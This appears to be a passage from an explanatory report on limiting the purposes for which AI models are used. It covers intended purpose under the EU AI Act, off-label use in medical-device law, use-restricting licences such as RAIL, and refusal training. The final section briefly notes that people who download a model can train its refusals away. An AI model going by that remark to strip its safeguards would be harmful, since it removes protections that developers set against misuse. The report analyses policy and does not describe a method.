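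Read literally, the definition for datasets goes further. A developer who worked out why the beekeeper wrote her post could perhaps train a model to give advice on beekeeping, but not one that also drafts contracts. Text on the web was written for millions of purposes, and no single model could serve them all. The proposal would therefore end the training of large language models on scraped text, unless the regulator interpreted compatibility so broadly that the rule hardly restricted anyone.

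According to openparliament.ca, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Canadian members of parliament that stricter oversight of general-purpose systems would encourage developers to build specialised ones, which most users in business, science and medicine want. But he also said that developers can make a specialised system out of a general-purpose one, which requires training the general-purpose model first.

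### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act already attaches an intended purpose to AI systems, but the provider chooses it through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must normally share information with that company, unless it has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

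The Act treats risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk. An insurer that used the depression model for this would therefore have to show that the system was accurate and that its data suited the setting. A model trained on psychiatric patients might well fail on people who call a hotline to ask about a form, and the insurer would have to investigate this before using the model. Of the three existing approaches, Article 25 is the best suited to catching a performance failure.

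The Act does less about the rights harm. It would not forbid the insurer to use accurate depression scores just because the patients had volunteered their recordings for something else. Insurers must assess how such a system affects fundamental rights, but Mühlhoff complains in the interview that private employers generally don't have to. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also object that providers may word the purpose to avoid the high-risk category, and that the Act doesn't count reselling a model as a risk.

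Whether Article 25 applies depends on the category of the new use, not on how different it is from the old one. The seed company and the security firm both moved a model to a very different task, but neither new use is on the high-risk list. But once the high-risk rules take effect, a bakery owner who pastes 12 job applications into a chatbot and asks for the best three may become the provider of a high-risk system without knowing it.

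It can also be unclear how much of a general-purpose system counts as high-risk. MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI forbids customers to screen CVs with ChatGPT but makes an exception for a few large clients. All of ChatGPT might then count as high-risk, or only the version those clients use. The article describes the second reading as more proportionate because the versions have different intended purposes, but says companies can't be sure without official guidance.

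### Medical devices and off-label use

The Act's idea of intended purpose comes from product law, and medical devices show how such a rule works in practice. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears or approves a device for a stated use, and the manufacturer has to apply again to market it for an important new one. Doctors, however, may use a device that is legally on the market to treat their own patients for other conditions, which is called off-label use. Under the EU's device rules, whoever changes a device's intended purpose takes on the manufacturer's duties, which is similar to the rule in Article 25 of the Act.

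Suppose a company gets its depression model cleared as an aid for psychiatrists who treat adults. The company would need to apply again before advertising the model for teenagers, whose voices differ from adults'. A psychiatrist could still use it on a 15-year-old if she thought it would help, and she would be liable if she was negligent. Device law can therefore catch performance failures in the uses a manufacturer promotes, while the doctor has to catch the others.

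The insurer would face almost no restriction, because pricing a policy isn't a medical purpose and so falls outside device law. Doctors are free to go off-label because they have a duty to the patient, and an insurer has no comparable duty to an applicant whose voice it has scored.

*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) compares off-label use with the out-of-scope uses that developers list on model cards. Developers warn against a use because they didn't design the model for it or because they think the stakes are too high, as in safety-critical systems. Some say that the model is for research only. But the comparison gives model cards too much credit, because a doctor who uses a product off-label knows that it has met a regulator's requirements for at least one use, whereas a developer may warn against one use of a model without offering evidence for any other.

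### Licences that forbid particular uses

Developers can also restrict uses by contract. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argues for licences with legally enforceable conditions on how people use software and models. The best known are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. BLOOM, a large language model, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came out under licences of this kind in 2022. Such a licence usually permits everything except the uses it lists, whereas purpose limitation for models would permit only the stated purpose.

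These lists can deal with both kinds of harm. The licences for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion forbid discrimination, which concerns people's rights, and medical advice, which a model might get wrong. But a licence helps only against uses its author thought of. The packing plant, for example, would have had to imagine somebody looking for viruses to forbid it.

Such terms are seldom carried over when a model is reused, as the tracing of models on Hugging Face and GitHub showed. They are also hard to enforce. Usually only the licensor can sue, and it first has to find out about the breach. A job applicant rejected by a model has no contract with the developer and may never hear of the licence. Few developers are publicly known to have gone to court over a forbidden use.

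Some developers also train their models to refuse forbidden requests, which doesn't require a lawsuit. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), OpenAI reported fine-tuning GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. Meta's list of risks for Llama 2 included unqualified medical, financial and legal advice as well as crime and hate, so its training was partly aimed at performance failures. But a refusal depends on what the request reveals. A chatbot may refuse to give a diagnosis, yet it can't tell whether a request to summarise a discharge letter comes from a student practising or a hospital about to file the result. People who download a model can also train the refusals away. The hospital's depression model couldn't refuse at all, because it only takes a recording and returns a score.
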